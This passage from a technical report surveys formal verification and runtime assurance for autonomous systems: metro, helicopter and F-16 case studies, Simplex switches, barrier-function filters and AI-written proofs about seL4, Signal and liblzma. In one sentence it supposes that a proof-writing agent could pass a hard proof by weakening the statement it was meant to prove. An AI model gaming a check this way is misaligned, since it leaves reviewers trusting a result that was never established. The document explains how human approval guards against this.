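Care-O-bot's users can also create new behaviours, and a new rule may interfere with an old one. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop organised by Marie Farrell and three colleagues, says that the researchers provided verification support for behaviours that users enter. Model checking suits this task because a computer can repeat the check after every change and the user doesn't have to write a proof.

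#### Beliefs, desires and intentions

A belief-desire-intention agent makes the reasons for its choices explicit. Its beliefs are the facts it currently accepts, its desires are the goals it would like to achieve, and its intentions are the plans it has committed to. In the fridge example, the agent believes the door is open, wants the owner to know, and intends to go to the living room. A plan might be "if the goal is to inform the owner and the owner is in the living room, go there and speak."

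Luckcuck and colleagues list studies of rescue robots, a satellite and pilotless aircraft whose agents were written in the Gwendolen language. The model checker AJPF runs the agent program itself, trying the different combinations of information that could arrive from outside. It can prove, for example, that whenever the agent believes another aircraft is approaching, it eventually intends to take evasive action. The accuracy of the agent's beliefs must be shown separately, because an agent that never notices the other aircraft also satisfies this property.

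Simulations and physical experiments can reveal errors in a formal model. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a study of a robot that hands a table leg to a person during assembly. The robot has to check the person's gaze, hand position and grip before letting go. The team combined formal verification with simulations and physical experiments, and used the results of each to correct the models or requirements in the others.

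### Catching space debris

Farrell and colleagues also studied a robot designed to remove debris from orbit. It uses a camera to find a suitable place to grip a piece of debris, then catches the debris with an arm and pulls it closer without a collision. The software already existed, so the team had to work out its requirements afterwards.

They wrote 20 requirements in FRET, a tool that accepts sentences in restricted English and gives each an exact meaning in temporal logic. The requirements included producing a valid 3D image, choosing the best grasping point, touching the debris in the right place and applying the right force.

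The team used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, for the static proofs. In Dafny, a programmer states what must be true before and after a piece of code runs, and the verifier tries to prove it for every input. For code that picks the best grasping point from a list, the final condition could be that the chosen point is valid and no other valid point has a higher score. The proof needs a loop invariant, which here is that the current choice is the best of the points examined so far. The proof applies to robot code written in another language only if that code behaves the same way as the Dafny version.

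A proof about the selection code cannot establish that the gripper touches the debris in the chosen place. The team therefore also used runtime monitors, which check messages between the robot's components against the requirements while the robot operates. In tests in simulation and on physical equipment, the monitors detected faults that the team had deliberately introduced. These tests don't show how many unexpected faults the monitors would catch.

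Some requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation were not met on the physical robot because of its hardware limits. A proof based on the simulated robot would also have left out those limits, so finding them required tests on the hardware.

### Following a pipe under water

DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded work on an autonomous underwater vehicle as part of its Assured Autonomy programme. The vehicle follows a pipe or cable along the seabed while avoiding obstacles. It has no GPS, communicates poorly with the surface, and must cope with currents it cannot predict exactly. A neural network labels the parts of each sonar image so that the vehicle can find the pipe.

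The team broke the mission's main goal into smaller claims and linked each to supporting evidence. This makes it possible to separate what was verified from what was tested:

| Part of the system | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Networks that label sonar images | Neural network verification |
| Vehicle and controller together | Closed-loop verification of some aspects |
| Model of the vehicle | Comparison with simulations |
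| Changing currents and other disturbances | Reachability analysis while the vehicle operates, with tests |
| Faults during a mission | Runtime monitoring |

The workshop report doesn't name the properties in the first two rows, so readers can't judge how much they contribute to safety. If the property was local robustness, the usual choice for image networks, proving it would not show whether the sonar labels are right.

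Running the reachability analysis during the mission allows it to use updated estimates of the currents. Suppose the current could push the vehicle off course by up to 0.3 metres per second. Over the next five seconds the vehicle could drift 1.5 metres, so it has to stay at least that far from obstacles. If new measurements reduce the uncertainty to 0.1 metres per second, half a metre is enough. A proof completed before launch would have to allow for the strongest current expected anywhere on the route. However, the analysis is valid only if the true current stays within the estimated range, and the workshop report lists uncertainty about the environment as an open problem.

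### How much weight these cases can bear

The faults are the most reliable findings. Anyone can replay Bak and Tran's collisions on the original networks, so it matters little that they were testing their own method. Claims that a method is practical deserve more caution. Platzer, who created the logic behind KeYmaera X, co-wrote both studies of ACAS X, and Guy Katz and colleagues were testing their own algorithm. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* calls the debris study notable, but two of that study's authors organised the workshop.

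It is also hard to tell what the formal methods added. Simulations independently found both the "do not climb" problem and the mismatch between a network and the table. None of these projects had a second team test the same system on the same budget using only conventional tests. Bak and Tran's simulations come closest to that comparison, but they chose encounters uniformly at random. A falsification tool that searched for the smallest separation between the aircraft would have been a stronger baseline.

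Researchers also tend to choose systems that their methods can handle. Machine learning was not central to eight of the 11 case studies that the workshop's participants discussed, and only the underwater vehicle study involved neural network verification. The 63 papers in Luckcuck and colleagues' survey include several on robot football and foraging swarms. Teams whose proofs fail have less to publish, so the literature probably makes success look more common than it is. The workshop's participants recommend treating the choice of case studies as a research problem.

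ACAS Xu became the standard example partly because each network has only five inputs and aviation authorities had already defined a near collision in feet. A home robot that works from camera images has far more inputs and no comparable official definition of failure.

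## Evidence from systems in service and field trials

Engineers have used formal proof on working vehicles in two ways, neither of which requires proving properties of a neural network. They can prove conventional control software correct before installing it, as they did for a driverless metro line and a military helicopter. They can also leave the main controller unproven and add a small trusted program that overrides it in time to prevent unsafe behavior.

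### A driverless metro line

Paris Métro line 14 opened in October 1998 without drivers, so its software had to keep the trains apart and stop them in time. The operator, RATP, already had reason to doubt ordinary software development. Engineers had followed a rigorous process to write more than 60,000 lines of code for an earlier train-protection system, SACEM, but *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) reports that a formal model of the finished code revealed about 20 unsafe scenarios. The engineers corrected them before SACEM entered service in 1989.

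The developers used the B method for line 14, in which programmers prove the software correct while they write it. They start with an abstract model with variables, operations and an invariant. For a train's doors, the invariant could be "if the doors are open, the speed is zero". A tool then generates proof obligations, small theorems stating that each operation preserves the invariant. "Open the doors" passes only if it cannot run while the train is moving, and "depart" only if it cannot run while the doors are open. The programmers then replace the model with increasingly detailed versions, proving each time that the new version satisfies the previous one, until a program can translate the result into code.

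The models for line 14 were more than 110,000 lines long and produced 86,000 lines of Ada, a programming language common in safety-critical systems. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post on a system safety mailing list, reports 27,800 proof obligations, which covered only the safety-critical functions.

After finishing the proofs, the developers reported no bugs in this software during validation, integration or on-site testing, and none in the first decade of service. In 2009 the trains were still running version 1.0. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) states that software first developed with the B method still protects the line. CLEARSY sells the tool that checks B proofs, so it has a commercial interest in reporting the method's success.

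The years without a known fault don't show how much the proofs contributed. The trains run on their own track, away from cars and pedestrians, and there is no version of line 14 built without proofs to compare against. The clean test results are better evidence, because testers were looking for faults and would normally expect to find some in 86,000 lines of new code. SACEM's 20 scenarios are stronger evidence still, because each was a specific danger that a rigorous conventional process had missed.

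### A helicopter under attack

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme used proofs to keep hackers from taking control of vehicles. One test vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that could already fly itself. DARPA says that at the start of the programme, its red team of professional attackers could take over the programme's systems remotely.

The defenders rebuilt the software on the helicopter's mission computer, which talks to the ground station and directs the flight-control computer. They ran it on seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code matches its specification. Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, explains that seL4 divided the computer into two partitions. One held all the security-critical code, and the other ran the camera software on Linux. The researchers proved several properties of the whole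 system:

- The software has memory safety, so attackers cannot use stray reads and writes to insert their own instructions.
- Malformed or unauthenticated messages cannot harm the system.
- The vehicle acts on the authenticated messages that it receives.

The red team received the design documents, models, analysis results, source code and compiled programs. For the final test, it could also run its own code in the camera partition. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) describes one entry point, a USB port the helicopter used to store flight data. The camera was a valuable target because it could guide the aircraft, for example by locking on to a point on the ground and making the helicopter circle it.

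The red team attacked during a flight in Arizona. It compromised some subsystems but could not affect the helicopter's safe operation. DARPA says that the two test pilots on board could not tell the difference between flying this version and the original. In 2021 DARPA also invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to attack the programme's quadcopter. They failed too, according to Gernot Heiser (2021), whose team had helped secure it with seL4.

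HACMS gives a clearer comparison than line 14 because the red team attacked systems before and after the defenders' work. But the defenders both changed the architecture and proved properties of it, and separating the camera from the flight controls might have stopped some attacks even without a proof.

The proofs also don't cover whether a command is safe. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that HACMS did not consider commands that look harmless but make the vehicle fail. If the helicopter received a correctly authenticated order to fly into a hillside, all three properties above would still hold, and the third means that the helicopter would act on the order.

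Collins Aerospace (2025) ran unmodified software for a multi-drone surveillance mission inside a virtual machine on seL4. The test used real computers but simulated drones. A developer could isolate a neural network in the same way, but the network could still send a dangerous command through a channel it is allowed to use.

### Simplex: switching to a trusted backup

Runtime assurance checks a controller's commands as the system runs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the Simplex design, in which a switch can transfer control from an untrusted main controller to a trusted backup. The main controller can be a neural network or a human pilot. The switch must act while the backup can still keep the system safe.

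For the car approaching an obstacle, the backup is to brake at b. Each time the main controller requests an acceleration u, the switch predicts the speed and remaining distance at the next decision, ε seconds later:

v₁ = v + uε,  d₁ = d − vε − uε²/2.

It accepts the request if v₁² ≤ 2bd₁, which means that the car could still stop in time by braking from there. Otherwise it brakes now. With b = 5 metres per second squared and ε = 0.1 seconds, a car that is 45 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second might request an acceleration of 2:

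1. The predicted speed is 20.2 metres per second and the predicted distance is 42.99 metres. Stopping would take 40.80 metres, so the switch accepts.
2. If the controller requests the same acceleration again, the predicted speed is 20.4 and the distance is 40.96. Stopping would take 41.62 metres, so the switch rejects the request and brakes.
3. If the brakes stay on, the car stops with 2.19 metres to spare.

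The proof works by induction. If the switch accepts a command, the backup will still work at the next decision. If it rejects one, the backup takes over from a state in which it works. This argument holds for any main controller, so a developer can retrain a neural network without repeating the proof.

The switch also needs a rule for returning control. In this example, the car slows to 15.2 metres per second after one second of braking, and the controller's request passes the test again. An unlatched switch would let the car accelerate for a tenth of a second and then brake hard again. A latched switch keeps the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as the car coming to a stop.

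A formula like v² ≤ 2bd may be impossible to write down for more complicated machines. The computer can instead simulate the backup from the predicted state and check that it ends in a state where the machine can safely remain, such as a standstill for a car or a circular holding pattern for an aeroplane. Hobbs and colleagues say this is often easier than calculating all the safe states in advance, but longer predictions are more sensitive to noise and errors in the model.

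### Filters, shields and monitors derived from proofs

Switching straight to full braking can be uncomfortable and wear out equipment. A control-barrier-function filter adjusts the command gradually. It uses a function h that is zero or positive at every safe state, the opposite sign convention from the earlier barrier certificates. If the equations of motion are x′ = f(x) + g(x)u and the main controller requests u_des, the filter solves this quadratic programme:

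minimise ‖u − u_des‖²  subject to  ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0,

with u inside the machine's physical limits. The first term of the constraint is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The filter therefore lets h fall while it is large, but not when it reaches zero. Among the commands that satisfy this condition, it picks the one closest to the request.

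For the car, h = 2bd − v² and u is the acceleration. If α(h) = kh, the constraint becomes

u ≤ kh/(2v) − b.

The table shows what happens at 20 metres per second when the controller requests an acceleration of 2, with b = 5 and k = 1.

| Distance to obstacle | h | Filter's command | Simplex switch's command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 600 | 2 | 2 |
| 60 m | 200 | 0 | 2 |
| 50 m | 100 | −2.5 | 2 |
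| 42 m | 20 | −4.5 | −5 |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 | −5 |

The filter intervenes earlier but more gently. With k = 5 it would not intervene at 50 metres. The right-hand side of the constraint is never below −b while h is at least zero, so the brakes can always satisfy it. The main difficulty for other machines is finding an h with this property.

A shield restricts a learned policy to actions that are safe in the current state. For each state of a finite model, its designer works out in advance which actions keep the system safe whatever the surroundings do. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues treat shielding as a form of runtime assurance. A shield can also operate during training, so the policy can experiment without crashing. As in model checking, the number of states limits how detailed the model can be.

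ModelPlex, which supplied the contract for the highway networks, can derive more than one kind of monitor from a proven model. One kind checks each command, as in the highway tests, and another compares successive measurements with the equations of motion. A car braking at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s, for example, should be travelling at 19.5 m/s a tenth of a second later. If it is travelling at 19.8 m/s, the road may be icy or the brakes weak, and the proof no longer applies. The monitor can detect this mismatch but can't make the car brake harder.

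### Fighter jets that pull up by themselves

F-16 pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. According to DefenceTalk, 34 such accidents in the US Air Force killed 24 people between 1992 and 2004. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a form of Simplex in which the pilot is the untrusted controller.

Auto GCAS keeps predicting the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled wings level and pulled up at 5 g, and compares this path with a stored terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system carries out the manoeuvre, then returns control once the aircraft is clear. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g over Arizona. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and the system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the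 ground.

By the latest count, the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since 2014. A Lockheed Martin executive gave these figures in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), an article about plans to install the system on Israeli aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the same totals.

That company account describes decades of research and flight testing but doesn't claim that anyone formally verified the software in the aircraft. The saves are therefore evidence for the design, a monitor with a simple backup, but not for the value of formal verification. Air Combat Command reports 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. If the tests resembled real emergencies, the formula used for failure-free miles gives a failure rate below 0.18% with 95% confidence.

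It is also hard to know what would have happened without the system. The 2016 student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled up harder himself. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) describes a similar incident in Taiwan in December 2025, in an F-16 without Auto GCAS. The pilot lost consciousness and the aircraft fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet, but he woke after repeated radio calls and flew home. Some of the 12 aircraft might also have survived without Auto GCAS.

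Accident rates could help to settle this, but the available figures are hard to compare. The earlier accidents averaged 2.6 a year and the saves average about one a year, but the number of aircraft with the system and the amount of flying have changed.

### Checking a driving plan against traffic

In 2020 Christian Pek and colleagues published an online verification method for autonomous cars, which repeats a proof for each new plan while the car drives. It aims for "legal safety", meaning the car never causes an accident if other road users obey the traffic rules.

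The method computes where other road users could go without breaking those rules, then checks that the planned path avoids all of those places. It also looks for a fallback manoeuvre that brings the car to a safe state. If a new plan fails the check, the car can use the fallback it has already verified.

A car might turn left across the path of an oncoming car that is 60 metres away. If the oncoming car obeys the speed limit of 14 metres per second, it needs at least 4.3 seconds to arrive, so a turn that clears its lane in 4 seconds passes the check and one that takes 5 seconds fails. If the other driver is speeding at 20 metres per second, the car arrives after 3 seconds, and even the 4-second turn can end in a collision unless the developers allowed for speeding in the prediction.

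Pek and colleagues tested the method on critical urban situations recorded in real traffic. The car followed only safe paths, even when its ordinary planner ignored all other road users. This is a demanding test of the safety layer, but recorded drivers cannot react to what the car does. Selected situations also can't be used to estimate an accident rate.

### Flights with learned controllers

From December 2022, DARPA and the US Air Force tested machine-learning agents flying the X-62A, a modified F-16, and in 2023 they flew it against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The X-62A carried safety pilots who could take control, so these flights don't show that an automatic monitor would have been enough to keep the aircraft safe. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) analyses the hazards of testing a neural controller on such an aircraft, with monitors for collisions and for leaving the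 permitted area. It sets out a plan for safe testing but reports no flight results.

Shield AI, which makes software for military drones, has tested a monitor for Hivemind, its AI software for planning and flying missions. Logan (2025), in *Resilient Shield*, describes three tests:

- In June 2025 the monitor flew on a Cessna and issued "pull up" warnings about simulated terrain.
- In August it flew on a remote-controlled aircraft with Hivemind. When Hivemind planned a path into simulated terrain, the monitor intervened.
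- In November it handled four kinds of encounter with other aircraft. In another test, it had to turn left and climb to avoid both traffic and terrain.

Only the August flight is described as having Hivemind in control. Logan, a Shield AI engineer, doesn't give the number of runs or failures, or say whether the controller was a neural network. The tests show that the parts can work together in flight, but there were too few tests to establish how reliable the monitor is.

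### What the monitor needs

A monitor needs accurate information. If a car is travelling at 21 metres per second but the monitor measures its speed as 20, the monitor will calculate a stopping distance of 40 metres when the car needs 44.1. An extra margin can cover this error, but it can't make up for a camera that misses the obstacle completely. Auto GCAS has an easier task because terrain is stationary, so it can use satellite navigation and a stored map.

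Auto GCAS still depends on data from other aircraft systems, which can fail. In January 2026 a Taiwanese F-16 disappeared after its pilot reported a mission-computer fault that prevented him from seeing his flight path or altitude, according to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*. The aircraft did not have Auto GCAS. A former F-16 instructor told NOWnews that the system could not have helped if the mission computer had failed, because it needs that computer's data. Hobbs and colleagues list a requirement that Auto GCAS not act when a supporting system has failed. Otherwise, bad navigation data could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground.

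When a network processes camera images, its monitor may be as hard to verify as the network itself. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) raises this problem for an aircraft that uses a learned component to find the centre line of a taxiway. Collins combines several monitors and selects the one with the highest confidence. It generates the selection logic from a formal specification, with a proof of correctness, but this proof cannot show that the monitors' confidence is justified.

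A safe backup action also has to be available. An F-16 can usually escape the ground by climbing, but a car halfway through overtaking may be unable to brake or accelerate safely, so its monitor has to find a way out before the car starts to overtake. Stopping is not always safe either, for example on a railway crossing. For an aircraft that has to avoid both the ground and a forbidden area, Hobbs and colleagues describe one design that deals with the most urgent danger first and may enter the forbidden area as a result. An integrated system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

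Frequent intervention can make a safe system useless. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and the system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers used the results to decide that the system should act no earlier than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment for recovery, by which time an alert pilot would already have pulled up. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off.

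Traffic makes this balance harder to strike. At 30 metres per second, a car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs a gap of about 34 metres behind one that can brake at 8, before any allowance for reaction time. Other drivers may keep moving into that gap, and the monitor would have to slow the car each time. If the developer assumes that the car ahead never brakes harder than 5, the required gap before reaction time falls to zero, but the proof no longer covers an emergency stop by the car ahead.

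## How much labour a proof takes, by hand and with AI

Designers of runtime monitors keep the proven part of a system small, partly because proofs have taken so much skilled labour. The best-known record of that labour is for seL4, the kernel that protected the Little Bird helicopter.

### Twenty person-years for one kernel

In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that the C code of the seL4 kernel meets its specification. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C. The proof, written for the proof checker Isabelle, has about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C.

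Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took about 20. Nine of the 20 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and 11 into the proof of seL4 itself. Klein and colleagues estimated that proving a second, similar kernel correct would take about six person-years.

Most of the 11 person-years went into finding and proving invariants. The team worked in two stages, from the specification to a detailed prototype and from the prototype to the C code. The first stage took eight person-years, and invariants accounted for about 80% of that.

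Changing the kernel meant repairing the proof, and the effort required had little to do with how much code changed. One new system call, which combined several existing ones, took a day to design and write and less than a week to prove. Adding a single-use permission to reply to a message affected less than 5% of the code but broke many invariants, and repairing the proof took about a person-year.

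Cryptographic software has been similarly laborious to verify. Bhargavan says in *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography* that each verified component of an internet security protocol needs many PhD student-years. For code in C and assembly language, 90% of the time goes into proving memory safety.

A proof about a vehicle involves the same kinds of work, but someone also has to model the physics. For the car approaching an obstacle:

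- **Modelling** means choosing equations such as v′ = −b and measuring how hard the brakes can be relied on to work.
- **Specification** means deciding what the car must never do, and what it must still be able to do.
- **Finding invariants** means discovering v² ≤ 2bd.
- **Proof** means showing that braking and permitted acceleration both preserve the invariant.
- **Repair** means repeating some of this when the software, the brakes or the requirements change.

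Researchers usually report the length or computing time of hybrid-system proofs rather than the hours worked, so there is no good equivalent of seL4's figures. The drug-dosing proof, for example, is about 1,200 lines long. In the ACAS X proofs, most of the effort went into simplifying arithmetic.

### What coding agents have changed

AI agents can now write much of a proof. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Anthropic's Claude Code can complete many complex proof steps independently but still needs a human "project manager". Galois sells formal-methods work, so it knows the field well but also benefits from interest in it.

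Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, is the usual choice for this work. Lean FRO (2026), the nonprofit that develops Lean, describes a proof about the borrow checker of the programming language Move. A borrow checker stops programs from misusing references to data. The proof took 27 working days with AI, about three-quarters less than the five to six months estimated without it, but nobody did the work without AI to test the estimate.

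Agents can also move an existing proof from one proof assistant to another. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel coding agents helped port CompCert, a verified C compiler, to Lean in six weeks. The original proof took years, but a port starts with definitions, theorems and a proof strategy that already work.

In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote proofs about SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. The proofs show that 16,700 lines of Rust code are memory-safe, never stop with an unexpected error and compute the right results. They take up 237,000 lines of Lean, about 14 for each line of Rust.

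Along with AI, the Rust programming language helped make this practical. Rust's rules about which part of a program owns each piece of data prevent many memory errors. Ho and colleagues use Aeneas, a tool that relies on those rules to translate the code into ordinary mathematical functions. This removes much of the reasoning about memory that took up 90% of the time in Bhargavan's account. Experts still had to design and review the formal versions of the cryptographic standards.

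*Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) specifies how agents and people divide the work of verifying parts of liblzma, a widely used compression library written in C. Agents write and repair the proofs and may suggest changes to the specifications, but a person must approve every such change. Otherwise, an agent could finish a difficult proof by weakening the statement it was supposed to prove.

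The project completed 22 proofs about parts of the decoder. It also found code that adds zero to a null pointer and code that subtracts one null pointer from another, both of which the C standard leaves undefined. However, the best-known attack on the library exploited its build and release process, so proofs about the decoder's source code would not have stopped it.

### Six million lines about Signal

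The largest project so far concerns Signal's encryption protocol, which WhatsApp and Google Messages also use. In November, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code had verified the protocol's core protections down to machine instructions. The work took four weeks.

The team verified libsignal, Signal's own implementation of the protocol, after compilation for an Arm processor. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes the main stages:

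1. People set the scope and prepared instructions for agents with different jobs, such as writing specifications, proving theorems and coordinating the others.
2. Agents wrote Lean definitions of the processor's instructions, its registers and memory, and the behaviour of Linux processes.
3. People and agents drafted specifications of the cryptography, and the project produced about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the reasoning behind the protocol.
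4. Agents wrote another 5.3 million lines to connect that reasoning to the compiled program.

*Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes DeepMind as saying that human experts reviewed every specification. The total is over six million lines in the quoted text, but over three million in the announcement's one-sentence summary. Agents also audited the result and marked 1% of it for people to check. If that means 1% of the Lean, it is about 65,000 lines, which is a lot to read carefully in four weeks.

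Libnanews' *Signal* reports that the proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description that readers have to trust. The proof also assumes that the basic cryptographic operations satisfy their contracts. The theorems cover how two users establish a shared secret and keep changing their keys, including what remains protected after some kinds of compromise. They do not cover the rest of the app, so they could all still hold even if malicious code copied messages from the screen.

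DeepMind tested the specifications by putting two previously fixed bugs back into the code. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. The test is useful because a specification that was too weak might have accepted the faulty code. But catching two known bugs is little evidence that the specifications would exclude an unfamiliar one.

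Some coverage misleadingly compares the four weeks with seL4's 20 years. Klein and colleagues counted person-years, with many people working at once, while DeepMind gave calendar time. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that DeepMind did not disclose the project's cost and that earlier verification work by Signal helped to speed it up. Even so, probably no team could have written over six million lines of proof by hand in four weeks.

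The DeepMind researchers say most of their effort went into specifications. According to Tom's Hardware, their main lesson was that once proofs take little effort, the hard part is deciding what to prove.

#### Companies selling the work

Several companies hope to sell AI-written verification. Cade Metz of *The New York Times* names the startups &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence, and says that Anthropic and OpenAI have similar ambitions. Clark Barrett, a co-founder of &Truth, helped develop Reluplex.

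These companies are building systems that could verify in hours or days what takes experts years, but that speed is still a goal, and the companies have a product to sell. Metz adds that someone must still write the specifications first, and that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application. DeepMind's Swarat Chaudhuri says in The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* that there is "a long distance to go" before the method can cover all software.

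### Trusting the checker instead of the author

Nobody has to trust the AI system that wrote a proof, because a separate program checks it. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says that users need to trust only its small kernel, the part that checks finished proofs. Errors in the AI system or the rest of Lean's automation cannot make the kernel accept a false theorem.

Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. For example, it may not be obvious that x² − 4x + 5 is positive for every x. Someone who notices that it equals (x − 2)² + 1 has a proof, because a square is never negative. The checker only has to expand the bracket and compare the terms, whether the formula came from a mathematician, a language model or a program that tried formulas at random.

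The kernel can have bugs too, and agents that make millions of attempts are more likely than people to run into one. Lean therefore has several independent kernels that can check the same proof. Users also need to check the proof's list of axioms, the statements it assumes without proof, because Lean lets an author leave a step unfinished by writing `sorry`, and any theorem that depends on that step is unproven.

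KeYmaera X follows the same design, with a core of about 1,700 lines. However, it passes statements about polynomials to outside solvers such as Mathematica, so users have to trust those as well.

### A correct proof about the wrong car

A checker cannot determine whether the theorem describes the real machine. Suppose a car is modelled with brakes that deliver 8 metres per second squared, but its worn brakes deliver only 5. At a speed of 20 metres per second, with an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared and a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the earlier formula allows the car to accelerate when it is 27.5 metres from the obstacle. The proof for b = 8 is correct and any checker will accept it, but the safe distance with the worn brakes is 42.8 metres. If the car accelerates at 27.5 metres and brakes at the next decision, it hits the obstacle at about 12 metres per second.

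The specification can also be vacuously true. For the home robot, "always (fridge open → eventually owner told)" is true in any model where the fridge never opens. In such a model, an agent could produce a valid proof of it without examining the robot's rules. The formula also sets no deadline, so a robot that waits a week before telling the owner satisfies it.

DeepMind's test with reinserted bugs would help with errors of this kind. An engineer could remove the reaction time from the car's safety test, so that the car accelerates at distances down to 25 metres instead of 27.5, and check that the proof fails. For the home robot, deleting the rule about the fridge should make the property false. If the property stays true, the specification or the model is too weak. Neither test would reveal the worn brakes, because both versions of the car would use the same wrong value of b, and finding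 that error requires measurements on a real car.

### What gets cheaper for physical systems

None of the large AI-written proofs described so far includes a differential equation. There is still good reason to expect some of the savings to carry over to proofs that do, because barrier certificates and loop invariants are hard to find but much easier to check. Suppose a language model proposes h = v² − bd for the braking car. The rate of change is −2bv + bv = −bv, so h never rises, and h is positive at every collision, which means the candidate passes both conditions. But h starts at or below zero only if the car is at least v²/b away, which is twice the distance it needs. A second attempt with 2bd in place of bd gives the exact distance, and checking the first took only a little computing time.

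*BarrierBench* (2025) tested this approach on 100 linear and nonlinear dynamical systems. Language-model agents proposed certificates and a solver checked them, yielding valid certificates for more than 90% of the systems. The same team designed the benchmark and the method. Success on these problems also does not establish that the method would work for an aircraft with twelve state variables, where the solver's check can become the bottleneck however good the proposals are.

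Verification tools also seem to take less labour to build than they used to, since Vibecheck was developed in two months. The software inside a runtime monitor is probably the best candidate for AI-written proofs, because it resembles the code in these projects and is usually much smaller. For example, an AI agent could prove that the code for the car's Simplex switch evaluates v₁² ≤ 2bd₁ correctly, taking any rounding into account.

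Developers may save the most labour on repairing proofs. *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, by Cryspen, which sells verification services, describes proofs about part of Signal's code that run automatically and raise an error when a change breaks an invariant. If AI agents can then repair most of the broken proofs, a change like seL4's reply permission might no longer take a person-year.

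When a manufacturer fits new tyres or a different camera, an agent can rerun the proof with new numbers, but someone has to measure them on a test track, in the rain and with a full load. For a perception network, this means collecting and labelling new images. Automating the proof does not reduce this work, so measurement will take up a larger share of the budget as proofs need less labour.

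## What engineers and researchers say a practical method must do

Engineers give other reasons besides labour for avoiding formal methods. Researchers have been collecting them since the early 1990s, and the complaints have changed little even though the tools have improved greatly.

### Standards from the 1990s

In *Formal Methods*, Clarke and Wing (1996) set out ten criteria on behalf of a working group of 27 researchers and accepted that some were ideals.

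- **Early payback:** the benefits start almost as soon as people begin using the method.
- **Incremental gain:** more effort brings more benefit.
- **Multiple use:** one specification serves several purposes, such as analysing a design and generating tests.
- **Integrated use:** the method works alongside ordinary programming languages, compilers and simulators.
- **Ease of use:** tools are as easy to use as compilers, and their output is as easy to understand.
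- **Efficiency:** an interactive tool responds about as quickly as a compiler.
- **Ease of learning:** developers need very little formal knowledge to get started.
- **Error detection:** the method is better at finding errors than at certifying correctness.
- **Focused analysis:** it analyses at least one aspect of a system well.
- **Evolutionary development:** it can analyse a partial specification while the design is still changing.

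They also wanted anyone offering a new tool to state its limitations, modelling assumptions and start-up costs.

One of their examples meets most of these criteria. In 1996 engineers at Bell Labs in Madrid had almost finished designing a chip component that transmits data, and nobody expected to find more errors in it. A verification team offered to check the design. Within five hours the team had written six properties and proved five of them. The sixth failed because of a bug that many hours of simulation had missed.

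For cars and aircraft, falsification comes closest to what engineers and researchers ask for, because it works on models that engineers already have. Deductive proof takes longer to give useful results, because the user may work for weeks before finding the right invariant. But falsification only finds errors, so once it stops finding them, it is little help in deciding whether a car is safe enough to sell.

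Heitmeyer's *On the Need for Practical Formal Methods* (1998) distinguishes light-weight techniques from heavy-duty ones, which require skill in constructing proofs. A light-weight consistency checker, for example, looks for missing cases and circular definitions. If a car's braking rules cover distances above 40 metres and below 40 metres, the checker flags the missing case of exactly 40 metres.

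Heitmeyer wanted familiar notation, push-button analysis and error reports that developers could understand. Her group also built a simulated cockpit where pilots could try out an aircraft's specification by operating the controls. She recommended writing requirements as tables. This was partly an argument for her own group's method, which uses them, but engineers at Lockheed had used tables to specify a flight program with more than 230,000 lines of code.

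She still considered heavy-duty proof worthwhile when the result could be reused. The chip maker AMD hired experts who spent nine weeks proving the correctness of a new division algorithm, which the company could then reuse in later processors. A proof about one product's specification is rarely useful elsewhere. By this reasoning, the theorem about the braking car is worth the effort because it covers every braking rate and reaction time, while a reachability proof for one version of one network has to be useful enough to justify the effort before the next version arrives.

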